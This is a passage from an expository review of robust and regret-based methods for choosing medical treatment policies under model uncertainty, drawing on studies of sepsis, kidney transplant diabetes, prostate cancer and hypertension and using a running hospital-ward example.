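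To choose Λ, Bruns-Smith and Zhou leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the predicted odds of treatment change. They apply this to the 72 hours after the onset of sepsis in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. The odds changed by at most a factor of 1.42 in 90% of cases and 2.48 in 99%. As they raise Λ from 1, the recommended treatment shifts from intravenous fluids alone toward vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. They stress that this is not a medical analysis. Choosing Λ this way assumes that no missing variable matters more than the recorded ones, and this assumption cannot be confirmed from the records.

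The method also assumes that, given the recorded state, the unrecorded factor does not depend on its own past values. This may hold for a patient's passing distress but usually not for poverty. In a simulation with a factor that tended to persist, the best simple policy had a value of 0, and ordinary learning from the confounded records gave −2.34. The robust method with Λ = 3 gave −1.86, recovering only about a fifth of the loss, although the actual confounding was at most 2.04. Adding the previous period to the state improved the result to −1.64.

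When a hidden factor persists, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) gets tighter bounds by assuming that confounding mainly affects a single decision. One test compared sepsis treatment with and without antibiotics in a simulator with a confounding level of 5. The bounds separated the two policies at confounding levels up to 5.6, while simpler bounds did so only up to 1.75.

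### Several causal models for the same records

*Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Saghafian, 2023) evaluates each policy under several causal models, all compatible with the records. It applies this method to diabetes after a kidney transplant. The drug tacrolimus helps prevent organ rejection but raises the risk of diabetes. Each month, physicians choose a low or high dose and decide whether to give insulin.

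Each of the four models has nine hidden health states, which combine three levels of tacrolimus with three stages of diabetes. Blood tests reveal these states only imperfectly, so the policy acts on the probability of each state, which the model updates after every visit. Saghafian rates a policy by

α × (lowest value in any model) + (1 − α) × (highest value in any model),

where α is the decision-maker's pessimism, from 0 to 1. In records of 407 patients at the Mayo Clinic, the learned policies improved on the hospital's practice by 10% for a fully pessimistic decision-maker and by up to 42% for a fully optimistic one.

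These gains are larger than the model's rewards make possible. The rewards are published quality-of-life scores of at most 0.95 per year, or 0.079 per month, and the monthly discount factor is 0.95. A patient who stayed in the best state forever would accumulate 0.079 / (1 − 0.95), or about 1.58, but the reported values of the learned policies range from 1.61 to 2.09. Current practice has a value of about 1.46, so no policy could improve on it by more than about 9%, and any reported gain beyond that must be estimation error.

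The case study also covers less uncertainty than its use of several causal models suggests. All four models lie close to one set of estimates, and the analysis assumes that their hidden states account for the doctors' reasons for their treatment choices. Saghafian developed an extension for remaining confounding but tested it only on synthetic data, assuming that unrecorded factors change treatment probabilities by no more than about 2%. The hospital's records cover visits in months 1, 4 and 12, and Saghafian interpolated the other nine months.

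A different kind of causal uncertainty remains even when the transition probabilities are known exactly. Suppose each of two drugs cures half of all patients. The drugs may cure the same half or opposite halves, so the second drug might have cured none of the patients whom the first failed to cure, or all of them. Comparing groups of patients cannot show which is true. Lally and colleagues compute bounds on what would have happened under a different treatment. These bounds hold for every causal model that satisfies two plausibility conditions and for every transition table within the intervals.

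One of their tests is a navigation problem in which the policy's true value is 333.

| Recorded paths | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data removes nearly all of the statistical part of the gap, but 138 points would remain even with unlimited data. Choosing one causal model to close the gap can lower the worst-case value of the resulting policies. In another test problem, policies based on a popular single model had an average worst-case value of −4.8, compared with 34.6 for the robust policies. Lally and colleagues leave unrecorded confounding to future work, so their bounds would not correct the ward's biased estimate.

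### Health states that omit relevant history

Bruns-Smith and Zhou give kidney function as an example of information missing from a health state. A 2014 diabetes model by Zhang and coauthors describes patients by HbA1c, as Zhang's robust model does. Kidney disease affects patients' later health, and guidelines recommend different drugs for patients who have it. Two patients with the same HbA1c can therefore differ in their later health and receive different treatments.

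An incomplete state can give the right value for an old policy and the wrong value for a new one. Suppose the ward's patients have a 4% chance of an emergency in their first period in High and a 14% chance in each later period. Their chance of moving to Low is 36% in the first period and 26% in later ones, and their chance of staying in High is always 60%. If the staff always wait, first periods make up 40% of all periods in High, so the average transition probabilities are still 0.30 to Low, 0.60 to High and 0.10 to an emergency, and the value of always waiting is still 0.871. But waiting for one period and then operating is worth 0.888, while the value computed from the model is 0.858. As a result, the model fails to identify the best of the three policies. If the first period were more dangerous than later ones, the model would overestimate the value of waiting once and then operating.

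Bruns-Smith and Zhou check for missing history by testing whether adding one more past period improves predictions of the next state. In the sepsis records, the first added period improved predictions at 13 of 17 time points and the second at 8 of 16. The third and fourth did not detectably improve them, so Bruns-Smith and Zhou kept two past periods. They estimate that adding a third would reduce the prediction error by at most 2.4%. The test cannot detect a missing variable that leaves no trace in the recorded history.

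### Noisy measurements

Measurement errors can look like changes in health. In the ward, 48% of patients in Low stay there each period and 2% move to High. If a faulty monitor scores 5% of Low patients as High, 2.4% will appear to have moved when they did not, raising the recorded risk of moving to High to 4.4%. Collecting more records from the same monitor will not correct this.

Noise also leads to wrong treatment decisions after the hospital adopts a policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the treatment of metastatic prostate cancer with the drug abiraterone. Continuous treatment removes the drug-sensitive cancer cells and leaves resistant cells to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug so that sensitive cells can hold back resistant ones. The existing AT50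 rule stops treatment when the blood marker PSA falls below half its initial level and resumes it when PSA returns to the initial level.

Xie and colleagues used a simulator that earlier researchers had fitted to PSA records from 32 patients. They trained a policy that uses the whole history of PSA results and tested it on 1,000 virtual patients. The table shows the average number of months before the tumor grew to 20% above its initial size.

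| Policy | Exact PSA | PSA errors of up to about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 16.46 |
| Learned policy | 50.35 | 32.96 |
| Policy trained with PSA errors | 45.94 | 44.49 |

The learned policy gives the drug in about 30% of months, roughly as often as AT50. For the 32 fitted patients themselves, with exact PSA, the average is 25.34 months under AT50 and 48.43 under the learned policy.

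Errors of this size are realistic for PSA tests. A reading that is too low can delay the restart of treatment until the tumor has passed the 20% limit, and AT50 loses nearly all its advantage. Training with errors avoids most of this loss, but the result is 4.41 months worse when the readings are exact.

### Change over time and between hospitals

Transition probabilities can also change after the analyst estimates them, for example when tumors develop new ways to resist a drug. To prepare for such changes, Xie and colleagues created 32 versions of the disease by varying the tumor's growth rate and the strength of competition between its cells. During training, an adversary chose the worst version in a fixed share of months, and the version was chosen at random in the other months.

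In the nominal model, the original policy achieves 50.35 months, and the policies trained this way achieve only 1.58 to 2.22 months less. When the adversary controls a quarter of the months, the policy trained for that share achieves 46.57 months and the original policy 39.12. Even without an adversary, random variation between versions lowers the original policy's result to 45.74 months, while the robust policies achieve about 53. The results were similar with 32 versions that Xie and colleagues had not used in training.

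Making the policy robust probably sacrifices little performance because the original policy was so closely tuned to one pair of parameters. Varying two shared parameters also rules out the extreme combinations of errors that a separate interval for every probability allows. But all the tests use the same equations, and Xie and colleagues chose how much the parameters could vary. The results therefore don't show how the policy would perform in patients whose tumors follow other equations. Training against one kind of error also protected only partly against another. With PSA errors, the policy trained against shifts achieved 38.65 months, compared with 44.49 for the policy trained with those errors.

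Differences between hospitals are easier to estimate. Suppose emergency rates at 21 hospitals, the number in the Kaiser study, average 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Even if each hospital has so many records that its own rate is known almost exactly, the rate at another hospital could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. An interval from the pooled records would be far narrower, because it describes the average hospital. A hospital without records of its own should use the wider range.

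### Rewards that are judged

Recording more transitions cannot determine how much a health state is worth. If clinicians assign a quality weight of 0.8 to the lives of the ward's emergency survivors, the value of an emergency falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the value of waiting falls from 0.871 to 0.846. Operating early then becomes the better choice, even though the transition probabilities are the same.

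The definition of the outcome can matter even more. Xie and colleagues count tumor growth as progression whether or not the patient is taking the drug. They also tried a definition from another study, which counts growth only during treatment. A policy trained under that definition achieves 53.79 months and AT50 achieves 52.60, so the learned policy's advantage falls from 20.77 months to 1.19. A rule that withholds the drug whenever possible also achieves 53.79 months. Xie and colleagues reject this definition because it ignores tumor growth during breaks, but their results depend much more on the choice of definition than on any shift they simulated.

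A fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so an analyst can easily find the reward at which the preferred policy changes. In the ward, waiting is better as long as an emergency counts at least 0.42, a number that clinicians and patients can discuss.

### Is a wider set a sound remedy?

A wide enough set gives a valid lower bound whatever caused the error. With 2,000 patient-periods in the ward, the set would be wide enough if the upper limit for emergencies rose from 0.116 to 0.13 and the lower limit for moves to Low fell from 0.275 to 0.27. But the analyst would have to know the size of the bias to choose these limits.

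A wide uncertainty set can even allow for history missing from the state, because the recursion lets the transition row change at every visit. But the set must contain the row for each relevant history, not only the average row. Widening the set does not correct errors in the rewards.

Widening every interval by the same amount also misplaces the extra uncertainty. Bruns-Smith and Zhou argue that choosing a set of transition probabilities directly "is not a plausible calibration approach for unobserved confounding". They consider it more credible to limit how strongly an unobserved factor affects treatment decisions. Their formula adds no uncertainty to a transition probability if every patient in the state received the same treatment (π = 1), and adds the most for treatments that few patients received.

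Biases often affect many rows in the same direction. If, at every severity score, staff operate on the patients who look unwell, waiting will look too safe in every row. These errors do not cancel, so a worst case in which every row is unfavorable becomes much more plausible.

When the radius no longer comes from data, the bound no longer has a confidence level. An analyst can say that a result holds if Λ is at most 2, but not that it holds with 95% confidence, and more records of the same kind won't change that. The choice of Λ can also determine the conclusion.

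It is therefore more informative to compute the worst case for a range of values of Λ, as Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest, and report where the decision changes. In the ward, the decision changes at Λ ≈ 1.24, without allowing for sampling error. An unrecorded sign could have that much influence if it raised the chance that staff wait from 50% to just over 55%.

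## Weighing the worst case against expected performance

An analysis can show how far a policy's results might fall, but someone still has to decide whether to take that risk. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) assigns researchers the task of establishing which possibilities the evidence does not rule out, and society the task of deciding what counts as a good result. In a hospital, the analyst would supply the uncertainty set and the worst-case deterioration, and clinicians and patients would judge how much deterioration is acceptable.

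In practice the tasks overlap, because an analyst who picks a confidence level or a type of interval is also deciding how cautious to be. With the same 200 patient-periods, the worst case for waiting ranged from 0.729 to 0.806 depending on these choices. Manski cites the philosopher Douglas, who argues that whoever sets a standard of statistical significance should weigh the consequences of errors in both directions. The same argument applies to the size of an uncertainty set, so clinicians should have a say in choosing it.

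### Decision rules applied to the ward

In the ward, operating early is worth 0.85 for certain. Waiting is worth 0.871 in the nominal model and between 0.793 and 0.941 over the normal-approximation intervals. Whether the hospital should wait depends on the rule it uses to compare these numbers.

The minimax-regret rule selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A policy's regret under a given table of probabilities is the value of the best policy under that table minus the value of the policy itself. If the hospital waits and the worst table is true, its regret is 0.85 − 0.793 = 0.057. If it operates and the best table is true, its regret is 0.941 − 0.85 = 0.091.

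| Rule | Waiting | Operating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest nominal performance | 0.871 | 0.850 | Wait |
| Highest worst case | 0.793 | 0.850 | Operate |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.057 | 0.091 | Wait |
| Highest average of nominal and worst case | 0.832 | 0.850 | Operate |

The case for nominal performance is that a hospital makes many such decisions. If their estimation errors are unrelated, some policies will do worse than expected and others better, and being cautious every time lowers total performance. The rule's weakness is that it ignores how reliable the estimates are, so a value of 0.871 counts the same whether it comes from 20 patient-periods or 20,000.

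The worst-case rule makes most sense when the hospital has a standard it must meet. The hospital can then choose the policy with the highest nominal performance among those whose worst case meets the standard, as with the cap on occupancy in the Kaiser study. If survival has to be at least 0.75, the ward should wait, and if it has to be at least 0.80, the ward should operate. Without such a standard, it is hard to justify basing the choice on a single extreme table, because the rule would reject waiting even if it were far better than operating under almost every other table in the set.

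A weighted average of nominal and worst-case performance is an obvious compromise. In the ward, operating is the better choice when the worst case gets more than about 27% of the weight (0.021/0.078 ≈ 0.27). For the women in Zhang's diabetes thesis, an uncertainty budget of 2 gives the highest weighted average for any worst-case weight between roughly 14% and 44%, so a committee that can agree only on a range of weights may still agree on a policy.

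However, the weight only has meaning for a particular uncertainty set. The ward's choice changes at a weight of about 32% with the likelihood region and about 15% with the L1 bound. A committee that chose 20% without looking at the set would wait or operate depending on which method the analyst used.

### The case for regret in patient care

Manski recommends minimax regret for choosing treatments when nobody can put credible probabilities on the possibilities. Regret measures the harm from not knowing the true probabilities because it compares a result with what the hospital could have achieved under the same conditions, while the worst-case rule depends only on how bad the result could be. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) adds that a rule with small maximum regret is close to optimal in every state the decision-maker considers possible.

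Manski criticizes how medical researchers use trials. They usually recommend the standard treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real difference. Manski objects that nothing in the theory of testing justifies this imbalance, and that the convention ignores how much patients lose from each error. Regret accounts for this loss. For a rule that uses data to choose between two treatments, the regret in a given state is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the loss that choice causes.

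We can use this to compare two rules for the ward. Suppose the ward collected its 200 patient-periods many times, always with 80 exits from High. The rule that chooses by nominal performance operates if there are 24 or more emergencies, while the rule that chooses by the worst case over the normal-approximation intervals operates if there are 13 or more.

Choosing by nominal performance loses at most about 0.005 on average, whatever the true share of emergencies is. Choosing by the worst case can lose about 0.04. This loss is largest when emergencies make up about 18.5% of exits, because waiting is then worth about 0.90 but the ward operates in roughly three samples out of four. The worst-case rule does badly by this standard because it often operates when it should wait, though it almost never makes the opposite mistake.

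Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, apply minimax regret to a choice with the same structure as the ward's. A clinician has to choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment for a patient whose probability of illness, p, is unknown. Surveillance is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if ill, so its average value is 1 − p. Aggressive treatment neutralizes the disease and is worth the same in both cases. If the clinician knows only that p lies between two limits on either side of the break-even point, the clinician minimizes maximum regret by acting as though p were halfway between them. For waiting in the ward, the halfway value is (0.793 + 0.941)/2 = 0.867. This is above 0.85, so the ward should wait.

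The midpoint rule shows that minimax regret depends on the best case as much as on the worst. That is a drawback in the ward, because the best-case table fits the records even less well. Its log-likelihood is 5.9 below the maximum, compared with 4.5 for the worst-case table.

Another objection is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the ward could also give a drug, and patients on it survive with probability 0.89 under the worst table for waiting but 0.70 under the best. Maximum regret rises to 0.89 − 0.793 = 0.097 for waiting, stays at 0.091 for operating, and is 0.241 for the drug. The rule now favors operating, although the hospital has learned nothing new about waiting or operating. A committee that uses regret therefore has to agree on the full list of treatments before it sees the results.

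Regret is also difficult to minimize in larger models. Song and Marrero cite a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. With only a few candidate policies and a few plausible tables, the analyst can compute the regret for every combination.

### Possibilities that are only partly credible

Every rule that uses an uncertainty set treats a table as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski consider this too rigid, and doubt that many clinicians regard every value inside an interval as equally possible. They propose giving each possibility a degree of membership, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully possible, and multiplying its regret by that degree. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not sum to 1, so a decision-maker can change one without adjusting the others.

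If the ward considers only its worst and best tables, it should operate when the worst table's degree is more than 1.6 times the best table's (0.091/0.057). Clinicians may find this ratio easier to discuss than a confidence level, although the degrees are judgments that the ward cannot confirm from its records.

The same weighting does not work for the worst-case rule. Suppose the worst table has a degree of 1 and the best table a degree of 0.6. The weighted values under the worst and best tables are then 0.793 and 0.565 for waiting, and 0.850 and 0.510 for operating. Waiting has the higher minimum, 0.565, so the rule now selects it, even though doubts about the best table should be a reason not to wait. Dominitz and Manski show that if all values are positive, a table with a degree of 0 makes every policy's minimum 0, so all the policies tie.

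### Treating similar patients differently

A hospital that can't tell which treatment is better could give each to some of its patients. In the ward this cannot improve the worst case, but Manski shows that it reduces maximum regret. The share of operations that minimizes maximum regret is the maximum regret of waiting divided by the sum of the maximum regrets of waiting and operating, or 0.057/(0.057 + 0.091) ≈ 39%. If the ward operates on 39% of patients in High and has the rest wait, its maximum regret is 0.035, compared with 0.057 if everyone waits.

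Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. But an investor bears both the gains and the losses, while in a hospital they fall on different patients. Some patients will have received the worse treatment by chance, and staff would have to explain that to them. The argument is stronger if the hospital assigns patients at random and studies the results, because both groups then help show which treatment is better.

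### Averaging over several published models

Sometimes the main uncertainty is which of several published models to believe. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2021), Steimle, Kaufman and Denton look for a single policy that does well on average across all of them. Let v_m(π) be the value of policy π in model m, and let λ_m be the weight of that model, with weights that sum to 1. The aim is to find the policy that maximizes

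Σ λ_m v_m(π), with the sum over the models m.

The ordinary recursion doesn't solve this problem, because the weight each model should get in a state depends on how likely patients are to reach that state in each model, which depends on their earlier treatment. Steimle and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard.

*Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity* (Steimle, 2019) describes a fast approximation that keeps the weights fixed. Working backward from the last period, it selects the action with the highest weighted value in each state, then updates that state's value separately in each model. In small random test problems, the resulting policy was never more than 1% below the optimum. Merging the models into one by averaging their probabilities gave policies that fell short by 3.5% on average and by up to 51.9%.

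In *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) developed exact methods for larger problems, since earlier exact methods could handle only small ones. They note that an analyst can also use several models to maximize worst-case rather than average performance.

Steimle's case study concerns heart disease and stroke in patients with type 2 diabetes. Each year from age 54 to 74, the policy determines whether to start any of six types of medication for blood pressure or cholesterol. Doctors use two well-known risk models, one from the Framingham Heart Study and one from the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association (ACC/AHA), and their estimates conflict. The table shows the QALYs gained per 1,000 women compared with never starting medication. The decision model counts QALYs only until the first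 stroke or coronary event, such as a heart attack.

| Policy | Gain in ACC/AHA model | Gain in Framingham model | Average gain | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for ACC/AHA | 205.2 | 1,401.1 | 803.1 | 269.3 |
| Optimal for Framingham | −155.3 | 1,670.4 | 757.5 | 360.5 |
| Multi-model, equal weights | 147.9 | 1,464.1 | 806.0 | 206.3 |

For women, the multi-model policy raises the average by only 2.9 QALYs per 1,000 over the ACC/AHA policy, or about one day of healthy life each. It reduces maximum regret much more, from 269.3 to 206.3. For men, it raises the average by 18.0 QALYs per 1,000 over the better of the two other policies and reduces maximum regret from 91.6 to 39.1.

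The worst-case rule would choose the Framingham policy for women. Women following that policy have fewer QALYs in the Framingham model than in the ACC/AHA model, so the Framingham model is its worst case. No other policy can do better in that model, so none can have a better worst case. The rule therefore gives the ACC/AHA model no weight, even though the policy is worse than no medication in that model. Steimle points out that this can happen in any worst-case analysis of a few models.

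The dissertation also compares several decision rules in two other case studies, one on machine maintenance and one on heart disease. The policy for the averaged model did quite well by several measures. The usual robust policy, which assumes independent errors in each state and action, could be too aggressive and could do worse than the averaged policy in every model. Averaging did poorly in the random tests, but the models there differed widely, and Steimle suggests that averaging may be adequate when the models are similar.

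Putting weights on models means choosing a prior, and equal weights are not neutral if one model is based on much better data. The analysis also assumes that one of the models is right, although the true risks could match neither. For two models, Steimle proves that raising a model's weight never makes the approximate policy worse in that model, so a committee can vary the weight from 0 to 1 to see the whole trade-off. The committee can also look for treatments that are recommended under every model. Under both models, the recommendation is that all the men start statins immediately, and the recommendations differ mainly on fibrates and some blood pressure drugs.

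### Menus of treatments with a limit on the loss

A single policy leaves no room for what a doctor knows about a patient or what the patient prefers. Song and Marrero instead give each health state a menu of treatments and limit how much patients can lose by choosing from it. For a set U of plausible models, the loss in state s is

max over models in U of ( value of the best policy − value of the worst policy that follows the menus ),

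with both values computed for a patient who starts in s under the same model. This is maximum regret, extended to cover the least favorable series of choices from the menus. The analyst tries to make the menus as large as possible while keeping the loss below a limit in every state.

In the ward, waiting can lose 0.057 and operating 0.091. If the hospital allows a loss of up to 0.10, the menu for High can contain both actions. If the limit is 0.06, it can contain only waiting, and if the limit is 0.05, no menu qualifies.

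Song and Marrero tested the method on hypertension treatment, using survey data on 4,590 US adults aged 40 to 60 without a previous heart attack or stroke. The model chooses from up to 196 drug combinations each year for ten years. About 32.0 million of the adults whom the survey represents have more than one admissible treatment at some point. The uncertainty is in each patient's future systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol. For each factor, a single number determines where the patient's path lies within a 95% forecast band. By the tenth year, the band for blood pressure typically extends about 44 mmHg above and below the forecast.

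They set the limit at 0.03 QALYs, or about eleven days of healthy life. Users of a common quality-of-life index regard a difference of 0.03 as clinically important, and 0.03 QALYs is that difference sustained for one year. For 93.6% of the 32.0 million adults, they could guarantee a menu that offers a choice of treatments and stays within the limit. When they built the menus from the central forecast alone, only 0.2% of adults had menus that stayed within the limit across the whole family of forecasts. Among the menus that failed, the largest loss they found for a healthy patient had a median of 0.30 QALYs, ten times the limit.

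The contrast between 93.6% and 0.2% is less dramatic than it sounds. The 0.2% describes menus, and a menu fails if even one series of choices from it loses too much under one forecast, so the figure does not mean that the best treatment under the central forecast fails for almost everyone. The menus also depend only on the year and the patient's history of heart attack and stroke, so they don't change with the patient's actual blood pressure. A doctor who saw a reading 40 mmHg above the forecast would change the treatment and avoid part of the loss.

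Adults with a guaranteed choice lose little health by following a preference. Under the central forecast, the best and worst selections from the menus differ by 0.0062 QALYs on average, or about two days. Patients who always take the fewest drugs on the menu lose 0.0030 QALYs compared with the best selection, and those who change drugs as rarely as possible lose 0.0023. The menus allow 98.4% of these adults to avoid at least one class of drug throughout. Even the worst selections gain 0.066 QALYs over the 2017 US guidelines, although this comparison uses the same model that produced the menus.

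Song and Marrero prove that no plan meets the limit for 3.4% of adults, and another 2.2% remain unresolved. Most adults without a qualifying plan have a low current risk and many admissible treatments. They should take few drugs if their risk factors stay low but many if their risk factors rise, and no fixed plan is close to optimal in both cases. This result is useful because it identifies patients whose treatment should depend on closer monitoring.

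The guarantee covers only the uncertainty in the forecasts. Song and Marrero fix the drugs' effects and burdens at their estimated values, and they leave simultaneous coverage of the forecast bands across factors and years to future work. In a sample of 244 patients selected to represent a range of cases, at least 234 still had a choice with the original bands, and at least 155 did with bands twice as wide.

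The method is also much less successful when the intervals vary independently in every row, as the usual confidence intervals do. In 432 artificial models with independent intervals, Song and Marrero could guarantee menus in only 87, and 48 of those had no uncertainty. In 244 of the others, they proved that not even a single fixed policy stays within the limit. The hypertension menus work because three shared numbers describe all the uncertainty for each patient.

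### What a clinical committee should ask to see

The modeling studies of intensive care, transplantation, diabetes and hypertension offer little evidence on how clinicians use information about worst cases. They report what policies achieve in a model, and none tests whether clinicians decide differently, or better, after seeing a worst case. Song and Marrero say that prospective studies could establish how clinicians use the menus and how the choices affect care. Dominitz and Manski likewise leave it to future research whether decision-makers find degrees of membership useful. The implied confidence levels in the transplant study do not show how clinicians use such information either.

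Song and Marrero cite research showing that lack of time and disagreement with the recommendations keep doctors from following hypertension protocols. An analysis is therefore more likely to affect a committee's decision if it takes only a few minutes to read. The following requests are untested suggestions based on the results above.

The committee should ask for the nominal and worst-case result of each outcome it cares about, such as survival, length of stay and occupancy, rather than a single combined score. It should also ask whether the worst cases can happen together. In the ward, the average stay for patients who wait is 4.1 periods in the nominal model and 4.9 in the worst case. But survival under the table that gives the 4.9-period stay is 0.92, better than in the nominal model, and the average stay is only 3.9 periods under the table that gives the lowest survival, 0.793. A committee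 that saw only the two worst figures might plan for a combination that no table in the set produces.

It should then look at the worst-case probabilities as counts of patients. In the ward, the worst table for survival corresponds to 30 emergencies per 200 patient-periods instead of the recorded 20, and 44 moves to Low instead of 60. Clinicians can judge whether they could have seen 20 emergencies if the usual number were 30, and whether other hospitals have rates that high. They can also check the worst case against the hospital's recorded deaths, as with the largest increases in the Kaiser study.

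The point at which the recommendation changes best shows the effect of set size. In the ward, the worst case of waiting falls below 0.85 once the intervals extend about 0.68 standard errors on either side of the estimates, which for a single probability is roughly a 50% confidence interval. The worst-case rule favors operating at both 90% and 99% confidence, so the committee doesn't need to debate those levels, only whether to use the rule. If the change came at 97%, the choice of confidence level would deserve much more attention.

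The committee should also ask whether more data would change the choice, and how much that would be worth. If the estimates stayed the same, the ward would need records of about 2,450 patient-periods of waiting for the worst case to rise above 0.85. Under the posterior from the sensitivity analysis, knowing the true probabilities would raise average survival by about 0.003, or three survivors per 1,000 patients, and further records of waiting can't be worth more than that. In the heart disease study, Steimle estimates that settling which risk model is right could be worth up to 28 QALYs per 1,000 men and 131.8 per 1,000 women, so another study is much easier to justify there.

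The choice also determines which data the hospital collects. If the ward operates on everyone in High, it stops collecting records of waiting, and its worst case for waiting stays at 0.793 however many patients it treats. If it waits, each new patient-period narrows the intervals, and the staff can switch to operating if emergencies prove more common than in the earlier records. A hospital that adopts the cautious policy should therefore decide in advance how to check whether the policy is too cautious, for example by randomizing some patients for whom the two treatments look nearly equal.
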